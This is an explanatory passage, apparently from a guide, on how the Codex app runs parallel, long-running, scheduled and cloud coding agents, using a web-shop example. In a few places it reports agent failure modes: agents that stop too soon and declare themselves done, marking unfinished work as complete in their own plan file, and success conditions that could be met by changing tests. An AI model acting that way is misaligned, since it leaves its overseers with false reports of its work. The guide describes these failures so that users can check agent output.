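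The product documentation is more careful, claiming only that Codex can run "multiple independent tasks in the same project without interfering with each other". The login repair is independent and merges easily. Working in separate folders doesn't make the export and the upgrade independent, because both depend on how the shop adds up prices.

Postponing the problem still helps. The programmer gets two clean diffs, can reject one job without disturbing the other, and can choose when to deal with the overlap. But waiting can make the overlap harder to resolve. If the export sits in its worktree for two weeks while colleagues keep changing `main`, the programmer will have more differences to reconcile and will remember less about both jobs.

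A good way to limit the damage is to merge one job early and let the other agent adapt. Once the upgrade is in `main`, and before merging the export, the programmer can bring the new code into the export's worktree:

```
cd ~/.codex/worktrees/export
git merge main
```

The programmer can then write in the export thread: "The shop now uses pricelib2. Update the export to match and run all the tests again." This time the agent's tests run against the new library. But the programmer has to notice the overlap and choose the order.

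OpenAI advises against letting two threads edit the same files, with no exception for worktrees. Following this advice prevents lost edits in a shared folder and most merge conflicts between worktrees, but it wouldn't always have prevented the broken export. If the export agent had written `grand_total` in `orders_page.py` and called the old library from there, the two agents would have had no file in common, and the function would still have been written for the wrong library. So when deciding which jobs to run side by side, it helps to check whether one changes something the other relies on, as well as which files each will edit.

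### What the agents still share

A worktree separates files. The programs that the agents start still run on the same computer, and they can collide there.

Ports are a common example. A port is a number that identifies one running program on a computer, so that a browser can reach it. If the shop's test website always uses port 8000 and the export agent starts its copy first, the upgrade agent's copy fails to start. Worse, the upgrade agent could open port 8000 and test the export agent's copy, without any sign that it belongs to the other thread.

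Databases are riskier because changes to them persist. If `.worktreeinclude` copies the same `.env` file into both worktrees, both copies of the shop connect to the same database. The upgrade agent might convert the stored prices to a new format while the export agent is reading them. The change would not appear in a diff, since it is not in any file that Git tracks, and deleting the upgrade agent's worktree would not undo it.

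Agents also share outside services, such as a test account with a payment company. Two agents that place and cancel test orders through one account can easily confuse each other's results. The default sandbox makes this less likely by blocking network access until the user allows it. Agents also share software installed for the whole computer. If the upgrade agent gets permission to replace a shared library, the export agent's next test run will use the new version.

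A team can remove much of this sharing with the setup script. For example, the script could give each worktree its own port number and create a small test database in its folder. If that is too much trouble, or only one copy of the program can run, the programmer can move the threads to Local one at a time and test each job there.

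## How agents keep working for hours or on a schedule

The login repair takes an agent a few minutes, but the upgrade could take hours if the shop calls the price library in hundreds of places and each full test run takes ten minutes. The programmer would like to start the upgrade in the morning, do something else, and read the result in the afternoon. That works only if the agent still follows its instructions after hours of reading and editing, and doesn't stop before finishing.

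Other jobs are short but recur, such as reading each morning what colleagues merged the day before. The app runs these on a schedule, as automations.

### When a thread outgrows the context window

A long job produces more text than the context window can hold. Codex then compacts the thread by replacing the older part with a shorter version, and the agent continues from there.

Suppose Codex compacts the upgrade thread whenever it reaches 160,000 tokens. This number is invented, and real limits depend on the model and settings.

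| What happens in the upgrade thread | Change in tokens | Tokens in the window |
|---|---|---|
| The thread starts with standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's prompt | +20,000 | 20,000 |
| The agent reads the library's release notes and 15 files | +60,000 | 80,000 |
| The agent edits files and writes short notes on its progress | +20,000 | 100,000 |
| The agent runs the tests four times, at 15,000 tokens a run | +60,000 | 160,000 |
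| Codex compacts the thread | −130,000 | 30,000 |

The window now holds the 20,000 tokens from the start and a 10,000-token summary of the rest. The agent can add another 130,000 tokens before the thread is full again. If its work adds a million tokens in total, Codex will compact the thread seven times, and the later summaries will be partly summaries of earlier ones.

A summary that short must leave things out. For example, the agent may have read in the release notes that refunds need a special rounding option in the new library, but the summary records only that `total` replaces `add`. Two hours later, the agent reaches the refund code and changes it without adding that option. A summary may also omit a failed attempt, which the agent then repeats.

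*OneDayAgent and the Long-Horizon Harness* (2026), a guide for Codex users, lists similar symptoms, with agents forgetting constraints from forty messages earlier, rereading files they have already summarised, and drifting from the original request. It attributes these to the harness, not the model. The model seems to matter too. In *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*, an article on OpenAI's developer site, Choi (2026) says GPT-5.2 could reliably follow instructions for far longer than earlier models.

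Bolin's article on the agent loop describes how Codex compacts a thread, replacing its history with a shorter version. At first the user had to type `/compact`, and the model wrote a plain-language summary. Codex now compacts a thread automatically when it passes a set length, and OpenAI's service returns a shorter list of items to continue from. One of those items is encrypted, so the programmer can't read it to check whether an earlier instruction, such as a rule about refunds, is still there.

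### Keeping the plan in a file

A file on disk doesn't shrink when Codex compacts the thread. If the agent writes its plan and progress into the project folder, it can open the file later and recover facts that the summary left out. For the upgrade, the file might contain:

```
Goal: replace pricelib with pricelib2 everywhere in the shop.
Rule: refunds need the old rounding option. See release notes.
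Done: orders.py, invoices.py. All price tests pass.
Next: refunds.py.
Tried: changing every file at once. 31 tests failed. Undone.
```

OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* (2025) recommends a plan in the form of a design document that the agent keeps revising as it works. The user mentions the document in AGENTS.md so that agents know about it. The user can also read the plan before the long part of the job begins. OpenAI says a very similar document enabled Codex to work for more than seven hours from a single prompt.

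Where the instructions are stored also affects how much of the context window they take up. *Codex 301*, a set of OpenAI training slides, describes a team at the company that spent five months building an internal product without writing any code by hand. The team keeps its plans and decision logs in the repository, and its AGENTS.md is a short table of contents that points to them. Codex loads AGENTS.md into every thread, so a thousand-page manual there would fill the context window before the agent started work.

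The agent usually writes the plan file itself, so the file can contain the agent's mistakes. If the agent marks an unfinished `refunds.py` as done, it will read that entry after the next compaction and move on. A good plan therefore gives each step a command that checks whether the step worked, such as one that runs the refund tests.

### Checking the work and knowing when to stop

Tests help during a long run because their results don't depend on the agent's memory. They can check whether the refund code produces the right amount, however many times Codex has compacted the thread. But a test only catches what its writer thought of. If nobody has written one for half-cent refunds, the agent can get them wrong and still pass every test.

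An OpenAI engineer, Friel, used a second agent to check a long run. In a talk that OpenAI wrote up on its forum, Friel described having Codex rewrite Bazel Diff, a tool that helps teams decide which parts of their software to rebuild after a change, in another programming language. The run took about 12 hours. Codex kept a plan file updated and created a "watchdog" agent to keep the work in line with the requirements. A watchdog isn't busy with the details, so it can notice when the work strays from the requirements, but it may miss the same problems as the first agent, particularly if both use the same model.

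Agents also stop too soon. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), a guide to a benchmark of long tasks, describes agents that stopped at a score of 0.92 as if they had finished. It suggests using a hook, a small program that the harness runs at certain points. When the agent reports that it is done, the hook prompts it to run the full test suite and list any failures. This catches an agent that skipped the tests, but not faults that the tests miss.

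OpenAI added a more general remedy to the app with the stable release of Goal Mode, which Kim's *Codex Goal Mode* dates to 21 May 2026. The user gives Codex an objective that may take hours and a condition for success, then comes back when the agent has met it. The condition serves the same purpose as "done when" in an ordinary prompt, and it too has to rule out changes to the tests.

### A racing game from 7 million tokens

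OpenAI launched the app with a demonstration of a long run, in which Codex built Voxel Velocity, a racing game with blocky 3D graphics that runs in a web browser. Even the shortened prompt that OpenAI published was detailed. It specified eight tracks, eight characters, eight items to use during a race and seven computer-controlled opponents, as well as speed boosts of 0.7, 1.1 or 1.5 seconds for drifting round a corner.

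Codex built a web game using one skill for developing web games and another for generating images. It wrote the code, made the artwork and tested the game by playing it, using more than 7 million tokens in all. OpenAI put earlier versions online so people could see how the game changed as Codex worked longer.

OpenAI says in its announcement that Codex did this "with just one initial user prompt", and later adds that Codex was then "continuously reprompted" with prompts picked at random from a list of ten. In the example it published, OpenAI told the agent to play the game, work out what was missing, add a few features, test each one by playing, and fix bugs first.

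The two statements are compatible if "initial" means the first of several prompts. A person described the game once, and the later prompts contained nothing specific to it, so nobody steered the design after that. But the agent stopped at the end of each turn and needed another prompt, which included a reminder to test, to resume work. Someone who typed only the first prompt into the app would have got whatever existed at the end of the first turn.

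Random prompts also suit a game better than most work, because a game can always take another feature and an agent that keeps adding them does little harm. The upgrade has a definite end, so an agent repeatedly told to find something missing could start changing code that already works.

### A design tool in 25 hours

Choi's article describes a longer, more structured run. Choi gave Codex an empty repository, full access to the computer and the task of building a design tool, a program for laying out screens and graphics. GPT-5.3-Codex, at its "Extra High" reasoning setting, ran for about 25 hours without interruption and used about 13 million tokens.

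Choi reports that the run produced about 30,000 lines of code. The slides in *Codex 301* give 45,000 lines for what appears to be the same run, with the same 25 hours and 13 million tokens. However, they list the model as the older GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI may have run the test twice or counted the lines differently. Choi's figure is safer because Choi ran the experiment.

Either way, the code accounts for a small part of the tokens. At about ten tokens a line, 30,000 lines are about 300,000 tokens, just over two per cent of the total. Most of the rest presumably went to reading files, reasoning, running checks and rewriting.

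Choi considers "durable project memory" the most important technique in the run, and it consisted of four text files:

| File | What it contains | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| `Prompt.md` | Goals, things to leave out, fixed constraints, deliverables and "done when" conditions | Stops the agent from building something impressive but wrong |
| `Plan.md` | Small milestones, each with conditions for acceptance and commands to check them | Breaks an open-ended job into steps that the agent can finish |
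| `Implement.md` | Instructions to follow the plan, keep changes small and check every milestone | Tells the agent how to work |
| `Documentation.md` | Progress, decisions and the reasons for them, known problems, and how to run the program | Lets the agent and the user find out where things stand |

The agent worked through the milestones in order. After each one it ran checks, including the tests, a build of the whole program, and a linter, which flags suspicious or untidy code. If a check failed, the plan required the agent to fix the fault before starting the next milestone. This rule matters more in a long run than in a short one, because an early mistake in how the program stores its shapes would affect everything built on it.

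The plan also recorded decisions so that the agent wouldn't keep changing them. Without that record, an agent might choose one way of storing shapes in the third hour, lose the reason when its context is compacted, and switch to another in the ninth.

The finished tool could edit shapes and text, sync changes between browser tabs, restore earlier versions and export a design as code. Choi calls it "not perfect or production-ready".

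`Documentation.md` is the most useful of the four files for someone supervising several agents. After stepping away for hours, Choi used it to understand what had happened. The programmer at the web shop could likewise check on the upgrade by reading one page instead of scrolling through hundreds of commands. The agent writes that page itself, so the programmer would also want to run the program to check it.

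### How much the demonstrations prove

The two runs show that in early 2026 Codex could keep producing working software for a very long time. People can examine the results because OpenAI published the game and Choi linked to the design tool's repository.

It is much harder to tell how often this works, because OpenAI doesn't report how many games or design tools Codex attempted before these, or how many runs went wrong after ten hours. One success could come from a method that works nine times in ten or one time in ten, and a programmer deciding whether to leave an agent alone overnight needs to know the success rate.

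OpenAI also chose the tasks and judged the results. No outside programmer assessed whether the code would be easy to maintain, and passing tests is weak evidence of that. Both projects started from nothing, whereas the upgrade agent has to change the code of a shop that already has customers and years of old invoices, while colleagues keep editing the same code.

Choi connects the 25-hour run to research by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR found that the length of software tasks that leading agents can complete was doubling about every seven months. It measures a task's length by how long the task takes a skilled person, and reports the length at which agents succeed 50 or 80 per cent of the time. Choi's 25 hours are the time the agent spent on a single attempt. A longer run does not by itself show greater ability, because a slower agent would have taken longer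 to build the same tool.

OpenAI has replaced the models since then, so a programmer can expect more from a long run now than in February. The planning files take little effort to set up, and they are worth having even if the newer models need them less, because they give the user something to read.

### Setting up an automation

Suppose the shop's programmer wants an automation that reports each morning what colleagues changed. OpenAI's *Automations*, the product guide as it stood in May 2026, describes the steps:

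1. They write the prompt. It could be as short as this:

```
Read the commits added to main since the last working day.
Summarise them by topic, in plain language, with links to the
pull requests. Put anything that affects prices or refunds first.
If there are no new commits, report nothing.
```

2. They choose the project. One automation can also cover several projects.
3. They set the schedule. For unusual timings the app accepts cron syntax, a compact notation that programmers have long used for this. `0 9 * * 1-5` means nine in the morning from Monday to Friday.
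4. They choose between a new worktree and the local project folder. A worktree is safer for anything that writes code, as it is for an ordinary thread.
5. They can pick a model and a reasoning effort, or keep the defaults.

Users can also describe all this in an ordinary thread and let Codex create the automation.

At the scheduled time, the app starts a run in the background. If the agent has something to report, the run appears in the app's Triage section, which works like an inbox. If not, the app archives the run. Nobody is there to approve anything, so a run normally can't ask for extra permissions, and a command that needs them fails.

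At launch, OpenAI said its own staff used automations to sort new bug reports every day, find and summarise failures in automatic tests, write daily release briefs and check for bugs. The guide includes a prompt for a summary like the shop's, and another for finding and fixing a bug in the user's commits from the past 24 hours. The second prompt requires the agent to trace the bug to the user's own recent changes, keep the fix small, and stop if it finds only unrelated problems. An agent with a looser prompt, such as one to pick a file at random and improve it, could leave new unwanted edits to review every morning.

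Triage hides runs with no findings so the programmer has less to read. But the agent decides what counts as a finding, so an empty inbox may mean that there were no problems or that the agent missed one. To check, the programmer can set Triage to show every run and open a few that had no findings. OpenAI advises trying the prompt in a normal thread before scheduling it, and reading the first few results closely.

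Frequent automations can also create more worktrees than the app keeps by default. One that starts a new worktree every hour creates 24 a day. If scheduled runs count towards the default limit, the app could remove the folder of an export thread that the programmer left a few days ago. OpenAI recommends archiving runs that nobody needs.

### Starting fresh or returning to the same thread

The morning summary is a standalone automation. Each run begins with the saved prompt and an empty conversation, so a mistake from Monday doesn't carry over to Tuesday. Tuesday's agent also has no record of what Monday's agent reported, so an automation that looks for bugs may report the same bug every day until somebody fixes it.

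The programmer can work around this with a file, much as in a long run. The prompt could tell the agent to read a list of known bugs first and add any new ones to it. The list has to be saved where the agent can find it in the next run, since a file left uncommitted in one run's worktree won't appear in the next run's. *Codex 301* also describes an optional memory feature that writes a short summary of past sessions and adds it to new ones.

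A thread automation wakes an existing thread at set times, and the agent continues with everything already in the conversation. OpenAI compares this to a heartbeat. The thread can wake every few minutes, once a day or once a week.

This suits the export once it is a pull request. The programmer could have the agent return to the export thread every hour, check for new comments from colleagues and make the changes they ask for. The thread already contains the reasons for the agent's earlier choices, which a standalone run would have to work out from the code.

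OpenAI advises users to write a prompt that will still make sense after many runs. The prompt should say what to do on each run, how to tell whether anything is worth reporting, and when to stop or ask for help. Without a stopping rule, the export thread would keep checking a pull request after someone had merged it.

Repeatedly waking the same thread also fills its context window. If the thread wakes every ten minutes for eight hours overnight and each check adds 2,000 tokens, it grows by 96,000 tokens, mostly from reports that nothing has changed. Codex will eventually compact the thread and may lose the reasons behind the export. Checking less often is an easy way to slow this growth.

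### The computer has to stay awake

An automation on a project needs the Codex app running and the project's folder on disk. *Automations* (2026), an April lesson on OpenAI's training site, adds that local automations work best when the laptop is awake. If the programmer closes the laptop at six in the evening, the agent can't look for bugs at midnight. Neither guide explains whether a missed run starts late or not at all, so this is worth testing before relying on an automation.

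Long threads also run only while the computer is on (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI acquires AI agent orchestration startup Ona*, 2026), so a 25-hour run needs a computer that stays on for 25 hours.

One solution is to run the agents on a different machine. In April, OpenAI added support for connecting the app to remote computers over SSH, a standard way to control one computer from another (*Codex for (almost) everything*, 2026). To keep work going with the laptop closed, Denicola set up a virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside a real one, on a home desktop that is always on (*My Agentic Coding Setup, July 2026*, 2026). Denicola can now use a phone on a train to have agents fix faults in live software. This works well for someone who is happy to maintain a second machine, which most people would rather not do.

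### From cloud triggers to cloud environments

At launch, the app's automations ran on the user's computer, although people could already send single tasks to OpenAI's machines with the earlier Codex cloud. OpenAI said in February that it was building "support for cloud-based triggers", so that Codex could run continuously and "not just when your computer is open".

On 11 June OpenAI announced an agreement to buy Ona, formerly Gitpod. Ona offers customers a version of Codex in cloud environments that keep their files and tools and stay online when the developer's computer is off. OpenAI wanted agents to work inside a company's own cloud account, where the company controls what they can reach and keeps a record of what they do. The purchase still needed regulatory approval, and the two companies were to stay separate until it closed.

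OpenAI presented new cloud environments for Codex in late September, around the time of its annual developer conference. VeitB (2026) announced on OpenAI's forum, in *Meet the all new Codex Cloud*, that users could close their laptops and their agents would keep working. VeitB doesn't mention Ona, and it is unclear whether the environments use Ona's technology.

An environment is a prepared computer that new tasks can start from. According to CodeReport Global's *OpenAI Codex Cloud* (2026), the programmer first selects one or more GitHub repositories. Codex inspects them, works out which programming tools and libraries they need, installs these and tests the result. The programmer checks the setup and publishes it. Each new task then gets its own copy with the libraries already installed. This solves the same problem as the setup script for a local worktree.

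Each task also keeps its own files between sessions, including uncommitted changes and any tools the agent installed. If the programmer later adds a library to the environment, only new tasks get it. OpenAI still recommends committing important work to Git.

For the upgrade, the programmer would choose "Work in" and then "Cloud" when starting the task. They could then close the laptop, check the agent's progress from a phone and redirect it. The agent works on the code from GitHub, so it can't access edits that exist only on the laptop or a test database running there. Tailscale, which makes software for private networks, found that a cloud task can use its product to reach a company's internal services, but any machine the task needs must be switched on. On 6 October, OpenAI was still extending the new environments to paid accounts.

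### What runs with the laptop closed

VeitB's announcement covers tasks that a person starts. It doesn't mention automations, so the new environments don't by themselves fulfil the promise of February.

ChatGPT, however, has schedules and triggers that don't need an open laptop. In June, OpenAI gave it a more capable tool for scheduled tasks, with limits from three active tasks on the Go plan to 15 on Pro and Enterprise (Sood, 2026, *ChatGPT just got a feature you'll actually use every day*). By late August, paying users could also set a prompt to run when something happened in Gmail, Slack or GitHub (Bonifacic, 2026, *Free accounts can now access ChatGPT's upgraded task scheduling tool*).

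凤凰网's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026), a detailed Chinese report on OpenAI's September conference, describes team tasks that run on a schedule or when a new email or Slack message arrives. It also describes Dots, which Shipper (2026), in *Vibe Check*, calls persistent agents inside ChatGPT. Each Dot has its own cloud computer. OpenAI suggests, for example, having one watch for new bug reports, test and fix the faults, and draft pull requests. This comes close to what OpenAI promised in February, although Dots were initially available only on the Pro and Business Premium plans.

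| Kind of work | Where the agent runs | With the laptop closed |
|---|---|---|
| Local or Worktree thread | The laptop | Stops |
| Automation on a project folder | The laptop, with the app open | Doesn't run |
| Thread on a remote machine | That machine | Continues if the machine stays on |
| Codex cloud task | OpenAI's machines | Continues |
| Scheduled or triggered task in ChatGPT | OpenAI's machines | Runs |
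| Dot | Its own cloud computer | Continues |

The programmer can therefore leave the upgrade running in the cloud overnight. The nine o'clock summary can move to a scheduled task in ChatGPT if ChatGPT has access to the repository. The nightly bug hunt is harder to move because the agent must run the shop's tests, not just read its commits. Unless the programmer has a Dot, the dependable choice is still to schedule the bug hunt in the app and leave a computer on.

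## How agents use code to collect and analyse information

The shop's morning summary is unusual work for a coding agent because it doesn't change any code. At launch, OpenAI expected Codex to do much more work of this kind, reasoning that "everything is controlled by code".

An agent that can write and run code can do many tasks without a separate tool for each. Most office software, such as a help desk or a sales database, has an API, a set of commands that lets other programs fetch or change its data. An agent can write ten lines of code that request all of last month's complaints from the help desk and save them as a table, where a person would open the help desk in a browser and scroll. With a few more lines, it can remove repeated rows, draw a chart or fill in a spreadsheet. Willison made the same point on launch day, calling Codex "a general agent harness disguised as a tool for programmers".

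Besides writing the code, the agent needs access to the help desk, and some information isn't on a computer. A script can't count phone complaints that nobody recorded. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study of Codex users, OpenAI staff and paid academic contractors found large differences in use between individuals, organisations and OpenAI's own employees (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026). They argue that the model alone can't explain these differences, and that access to files and systems, workers' skills and ways of reviewing the results also matter.

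### Answers from memory and answers from records

Suppose the shop's owner asks a chatbot why complaints rose last month. If the chatbot can't open the shop's records, it can draw only on the question and its training. It might suggest late deliveries, a price rise or a faulty batch of goods. These can sound sensible because they are common reasons for complaints, but the chatbot has no evidence that any of them happened at this shop.

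An agent with access to the help desk can work directly from the complaints and use a script to count them. If a language model reads 700 messages and estimates how many concern refunds, it may well get the number wrong. A script counts the labelled rows correctly every time, although the labels may still be wrong. The script is also saved in a file, so someone else can read it and run it again.

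Chatbots now have tools too, but agents use them more often. Johnston and colleagues found that 60.3 per cent of Codex turns used at least one external tool in the week before 11 June 2026, compared with 21.9 per cent of ChatGPT turns.

### Finding out why complaints rose

Suppose it is now May, and the web shop had more complaints in April than in March. The programmer starts a thread:

```
Goal: Find out why customer complaints rose in April.
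Context: Complaints are in the help desk. Orders are in the database.
Constraints: Only read. Do not reply to customers or change records.
Done when: A two-page report gives the likely cause, the complaints
behind each figure, and the script that produced the figures.
```

The agent begins by writing a script to download the complaints. Many APIs return records in batches, and this help desk's API returns at most 100 at a time. If the script requests only one batch per month, the agent gets 100 complaints for March and 100 for April, and may report that complaints didn't rise. The programmer can catch this by comparing the row counts with the totals on the help desk's screen, which are 310 for March and 452 for April. The programmer should also check which sources the agent used. If some complaints go to a shared email inbox that the agent never opened, the table will be incomplete even though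 the row counts match.

Once the agent has all 762 rows, it has to deal with customers who wrote twice about the same order. It writes this script:

```
import pandas as pd

rows = pd.read_csv("complaints.csv")
unique = rows.drop_duplicates(subset=["order"])
print("Read:", len(rows), "Kept:", len(unique))
```

The first line loads pandas, a Python library for working with tables. The rest reads the file, keeps one complaint for each order number and prints two counts:

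```
Read: 762 Kept: 669
```

The script runs without an error, but the result is wrong. Customers who can't log in haven't placed an order, so their complaints have no order number. When pandas looks for repeats, it treats all the empty cells as the same value. It therefore keeps one of the 52 login complaints and drops the rest.

Someone who knows pandas well might notice this in the line that removes repeats. Someone who can't read code can still ask why 93 rows disappeared and have the agent list them. More than half would be login complaints from different people. The agent can fix the fault by comparing customers as well as orders:

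```
unique = rows.drop_duplicates(subset=["customer", "order"])
```

The script now keeps 720 complaints, 300 from March and 420 from April. It would still drop a second, different complaint by the same customer about the same order, so the programmer should look through the 42 rows it removes.

The shop also had more orders in April, 10,500 compared with 10,000 in March. At March's rate of three complaints per hundred orders, 10,500 orders would have led to 315 complaints. Growth therefore explains 15 of the 120 extra complaints, and the agent has to look for the cause of the other 105.

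Next the agent sorts the complaints by topic. The model can read each message and choose a group. This works better than a script that looks for words such as "refund", which would put "I don't want a refund, I want my parcel" in the wrong group. But the model doesn't apply a fixed rule, so a second pass may sort some messages differently. The programmer can have the agent save each label next to the complaint's text, then check 30 of them at random. If all 30 labels are right, the error rate in the whole file is probably below 10 per cent.

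| Topic | March | April | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late delivery | 120 | 126 | +6 |
| Wrong refund | 15 | 117 | +102 |
| Damaged goods | 75 | 80 | +5 |
| Login | 30 | 22 | −8 |
| Other | 60 | 75 | +15 |
| Total | 300 | 420 | +120 |

Refunds stand out, and 117 complaints are few enough for the programmer to read them all.

In its report, the agent blames the new price library. Nearly all the refund complaints came after the shop started using it on 8 April. But the timing also fits a change the shop made that same week, when it added a "Report a problem" button to its refund emails, which could have brought in more complaints without any new fault.

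To decide between them, the programmer picks five complaints and has the agent calculate each refund with the old library and the new one. For the first order, the old library gives $19.99 and the new one gives $19. The upgrade agent had missed the rounding option for refunds, so the shop had been dropping the cents. The complaints were valid, though the button may have encouraged people to send them.

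A good way to check the figures is to give a second agent the raw file in a new thread and have it work them out without the first agent's script. Rerunning the script would have been a weaker check, because the faulty version would have kept 669 rows every time.

### Saving the method as a skill

The shop will want the same report next month, with the same topics and without the mistake over login complaints. The programmer can save the method as a skill, in a folder like this:

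```
complaint-report/
    SKILL.md
    scripts/count_complaints.py
    references/topics.md
    assets/report-template.docx
```

Only `SKILL.md` is compulsory. It has to contain a name and a description, followed by the instructions:

```
---
name: complaint-report
description: Use for monthly reports on customer complaints.
  Do not use for replying to customers.
---
1. Download all complaints for both months. Compare the row counts
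   with the help desk's own totals. Stop if they differ.
2. Run scripts/count_complaints.py and list the rows it removes.
3. Sort the complaints into the topics in references/topics.md.
4. Fill in assets/report-template.docx, with the complaint numbers
   behind every figure.
```

The `references` folder holds documents for the agent to consult, in this case definitions of the five topics. The `assets` folder holds material for it to reuse, such as the template for the report.

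According to OpenAI's *Agent Skills*, Codex at first gives the model only each skill's name, description and location. This list is limited to about 2 per cent of the context window. If a user has installed too many skills to fit, Codex first shortens the descriptions, then leaves some skills out and displays a warning. The agent opens a skill's full `SKILL.md` only when it decides to use that skill. In instructions that Willison published, Codex also tells the model to open only the reference files that the request needs, and to run a skill's scripts where possible instead of retyping them.

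A user can request a skill by name, such as by typing `$complaint-report` in the terminal. Otherwise the agent chooses by comparing the task with each skill's description, so a vague description such as "helps with data" may keep a useful skill from loading. The agent would then invent its own topics, and May's table would not be comparable with April's. The programmer can usually tell from the thread whether a skill loaded, because agents tend to mention the skill they are using. A setting can restrict a skill to explicit requests so that the agent never starts it on its own.

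Instead of writing the skill folder by hand, people can use a built-in skill called `$skill-creator`, which prompts them to say what the new skill should do and when Codex should use it. Willison tried this in the app with a command-line program called shot-scraper. The agent inspected the program's code and documentation, then wrote a `SKILL.md` and a short reference file.

To share a skill with a team, the programmer commits its folder to the repository. OpenAI documented the folder's location as `.codex/skills` in March and `.agents/skills` by May. Colleagues receive the skill with the rest of the code and can review changes to it in a pull request. For wider distribution, OpenAI recommends a plugin, an installable package that can contain several skills and connections to other software. The skill format also works outside Codex. Anthropic introduced it in October 2025, and OpenAI had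 adopted it by December.

Sharing a skill spreads its mistakes as easily as its good methods. If the programmer had saved the first version of the counting script, every colleague who used it would have missed the same login complaints each month.

### Skills for documents, spreadsheets and Linear

The app came with a library of skills that OpenAI's staff often used. The most relevant ones for gathering and presenting information let the agent read, create and edit PDFs, spreadsheets and Word documents. Another connected Codex to Linear, which software teams use to track bugs and tasks. With these skills, the agent could put the complaint figures into a spreadsheet and file the refund fault as a bug. Other skills turned designs into working web pages, put websites online and generated images.

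A document skill helps because a file can contain correct data and still look wrong on the page. In a December 2025 example, Willison shows an agent with a PDF skill running into a problem with the Helvetica font, choosing other fonts and rebuilding the file.

OpenAI said it had built hundreds of skills for internal use, including some for writing documentation and reporting on growth experiments. In June it added six plugins for particular kinds of job. The Next Web reported that the plugins contained 110 skills and connected Codex to 62 business applications.

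Johnston and colleagues found that the share of active Codex users who invoked a skill rose from 5.4 per cent in the week ending 1 March to 26.6 per cent in the week ending 11 June. In the June week, the share was 25.7 per cent among people with personal accounts, 30.4 per cent in organisations and 96.2 per cent within OpenAI. Plugins and skills that users had written themselves contributed most to the growth. The figures don't measure whether skills improved people's results.

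### Research, planning and office work

*How OpenAI’s Codex Team Uses Their Coding Agent* is the transcript of a February interview by Every, a company that publishes essays and podcasts about AI. In it, Thibault Sottiaux, the head of Codex, describes using an agent for a scheduled task other than programming. Once a day, the agent searches the web for anything new about how users see Codex and sends him a short report, using a skill he has adjusted over time. The report can only cover what people say in public, so it misses users who gave up on Codex without posting about it. This omission would matter more if OpenAI used the reports to estimate how many customers are unhappy than it does for a daily briefing.

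Karel D'Oosterlinck, a researcher at OpenAI, uses Codex on a much larger scale and reported in early February spending $10,000 on it in a month. Before an experiment in an unfamiliar part of OpenAI's code, Codex searches the company's Slack channels, reads the relevant discussions and fetches experimental code that colleagues mention there. In a passage quoted by Willison, D'Oosterlinck says the agent compiles all this into notes "with links back to where each piece of information was found". Codex then sets up the experiment and chooses many of the settings.

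D'Oosterlinck can check a claim in the notes by following its link to the original message. The settings are harder to check, since D'Oosterlinck says choosing them without Codex would take much more effort.

In another job, Codex spent a few hours reading Slack discussions, screenshots and spreadsheets and produced more than 700 hypotheses to test, according to gu-log's *OpenAI Researcher Spends $10K/Month on Codex* (2026), a blog commentary on the post. The blog gives no figure for how many were right. Even at ten minutes each, a person would need almost three working weeks to judge 700 hypotheses. D'Oosterlinck worked with terminals, worktrees and a code editor, so these results are evidence about the agent, not the app.

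Every's business staff use the Codex app. Every reports that its head of growth, Austin Tedesco, was spending about 80 per cent of working time in it by spring 2026. Tedesco used Codex to turn meeting transcripts and Slack threads into a draft plan for bringing a product to market, to rebuild the company's dashboard of key figures, and to help with recruiting. A person reviews the messages Codex drafts to other people. A plan based on transcripts needs similar care, because an agent can mistake a passing suggestion for a decision. Asking the agent to quote the sentence behind each decision makes such mistakes easy to spot.

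OpenAI's *The Next Era of Knowledge Work* (2026) describes several customers. GroundVue, which makes public meetings searchable, uses Codex to find records scattered across the websites of about 90,000 government bodies and to build systems that keep collecting them. Taiyo Inoue, a mathematics professor in California, uses scripts written by Codex to update assignments and calendars on a course website, and estimates that they save four to five hours a week. OpenAI selected these cases to promote the product.

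### How many users are not developers

In the February interview, Sottiaux said that people should "probably be able to read code" to get the most out of Codex, but the audience was already widening. On 2 June 2026, OpenAI reported that about 20 per cent of Codex's five million weekly users were knowledge workers, people who work mainly with information, and a little more than 5 per cent were people with personal projects. About a quarter of users were therefore not developers.

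These categories describe what people do with Codex, not whether they can program. According to Johnston and colleagues, OpenAI sorts users into the same three groups by using software to label each request as development, other work or personal use, then assigning each user to their most frequent label from the past 30 days. An accountant who mostly asks for scripts would count as a developer.

The knowledge workers' requests also fit OpenAI's premise quite well. In a typical week, 72 per cent of these workers produced documents, images or other finished material, 41 per cent did research, and 46 per cent had Codex write code. Many of them presumably used code to produce a report or a chart.

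The number of non-developers using Codex on personal accounts grew 137-fold from a low base between August 2025 and early June 2026, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*. But fewer than 1 per cent of the people who used ChatGPT or Codex on a personal account had opened Codex in the 28 days that Johnston and colleagues examined.

The 20 per cent share dates from June, half a year ago. By late September, OpenAI was counting Codex together with ChatGPT Work, its agent for office tasks, and reported more than 35 million weekly users for the two combined, according to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). The June share can't be assumed to hold for that much larger group.

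### How much agents can do unaided

People have been giving Codex bigger jobs. Johnston and colleagues found that, in a sample of personal accounts, 2.1 per cent of active users in December 2025 sent at least one request that would take an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026 the share was 25.6 per cent. A language model estimated the hours from the text of the requests, so the figures reflect what people asked for, not whether Codex finished the work or did it well.

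The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients paid professionals to do, and measures how often the agent's result is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of the projects.

Scores have risen a great deal since then. In November 2026, a table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* listed scores of about 21 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 41.3 per cent for Anthropic's own Claude Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and published the table to launch its model. Even at the best score, more than half of the projects fell below a professional's standard.

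The index doesn't test the Codex app, and its scores don't measure how likely the complaint report is to be right. Freelance projects may be harder or easier than counting complaints, and the agents complete them without a supervisor who could ask, for example, why 93 rows disappeared.

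## What agents may do without asking

To count complaints or test a new price library, an agent has to run commands on the programmer's computer. Approving each one would use up much of the time the agent saves. But an agent that can run any command without approval might delete the wrong folder or send the shop's database password to a stranger.

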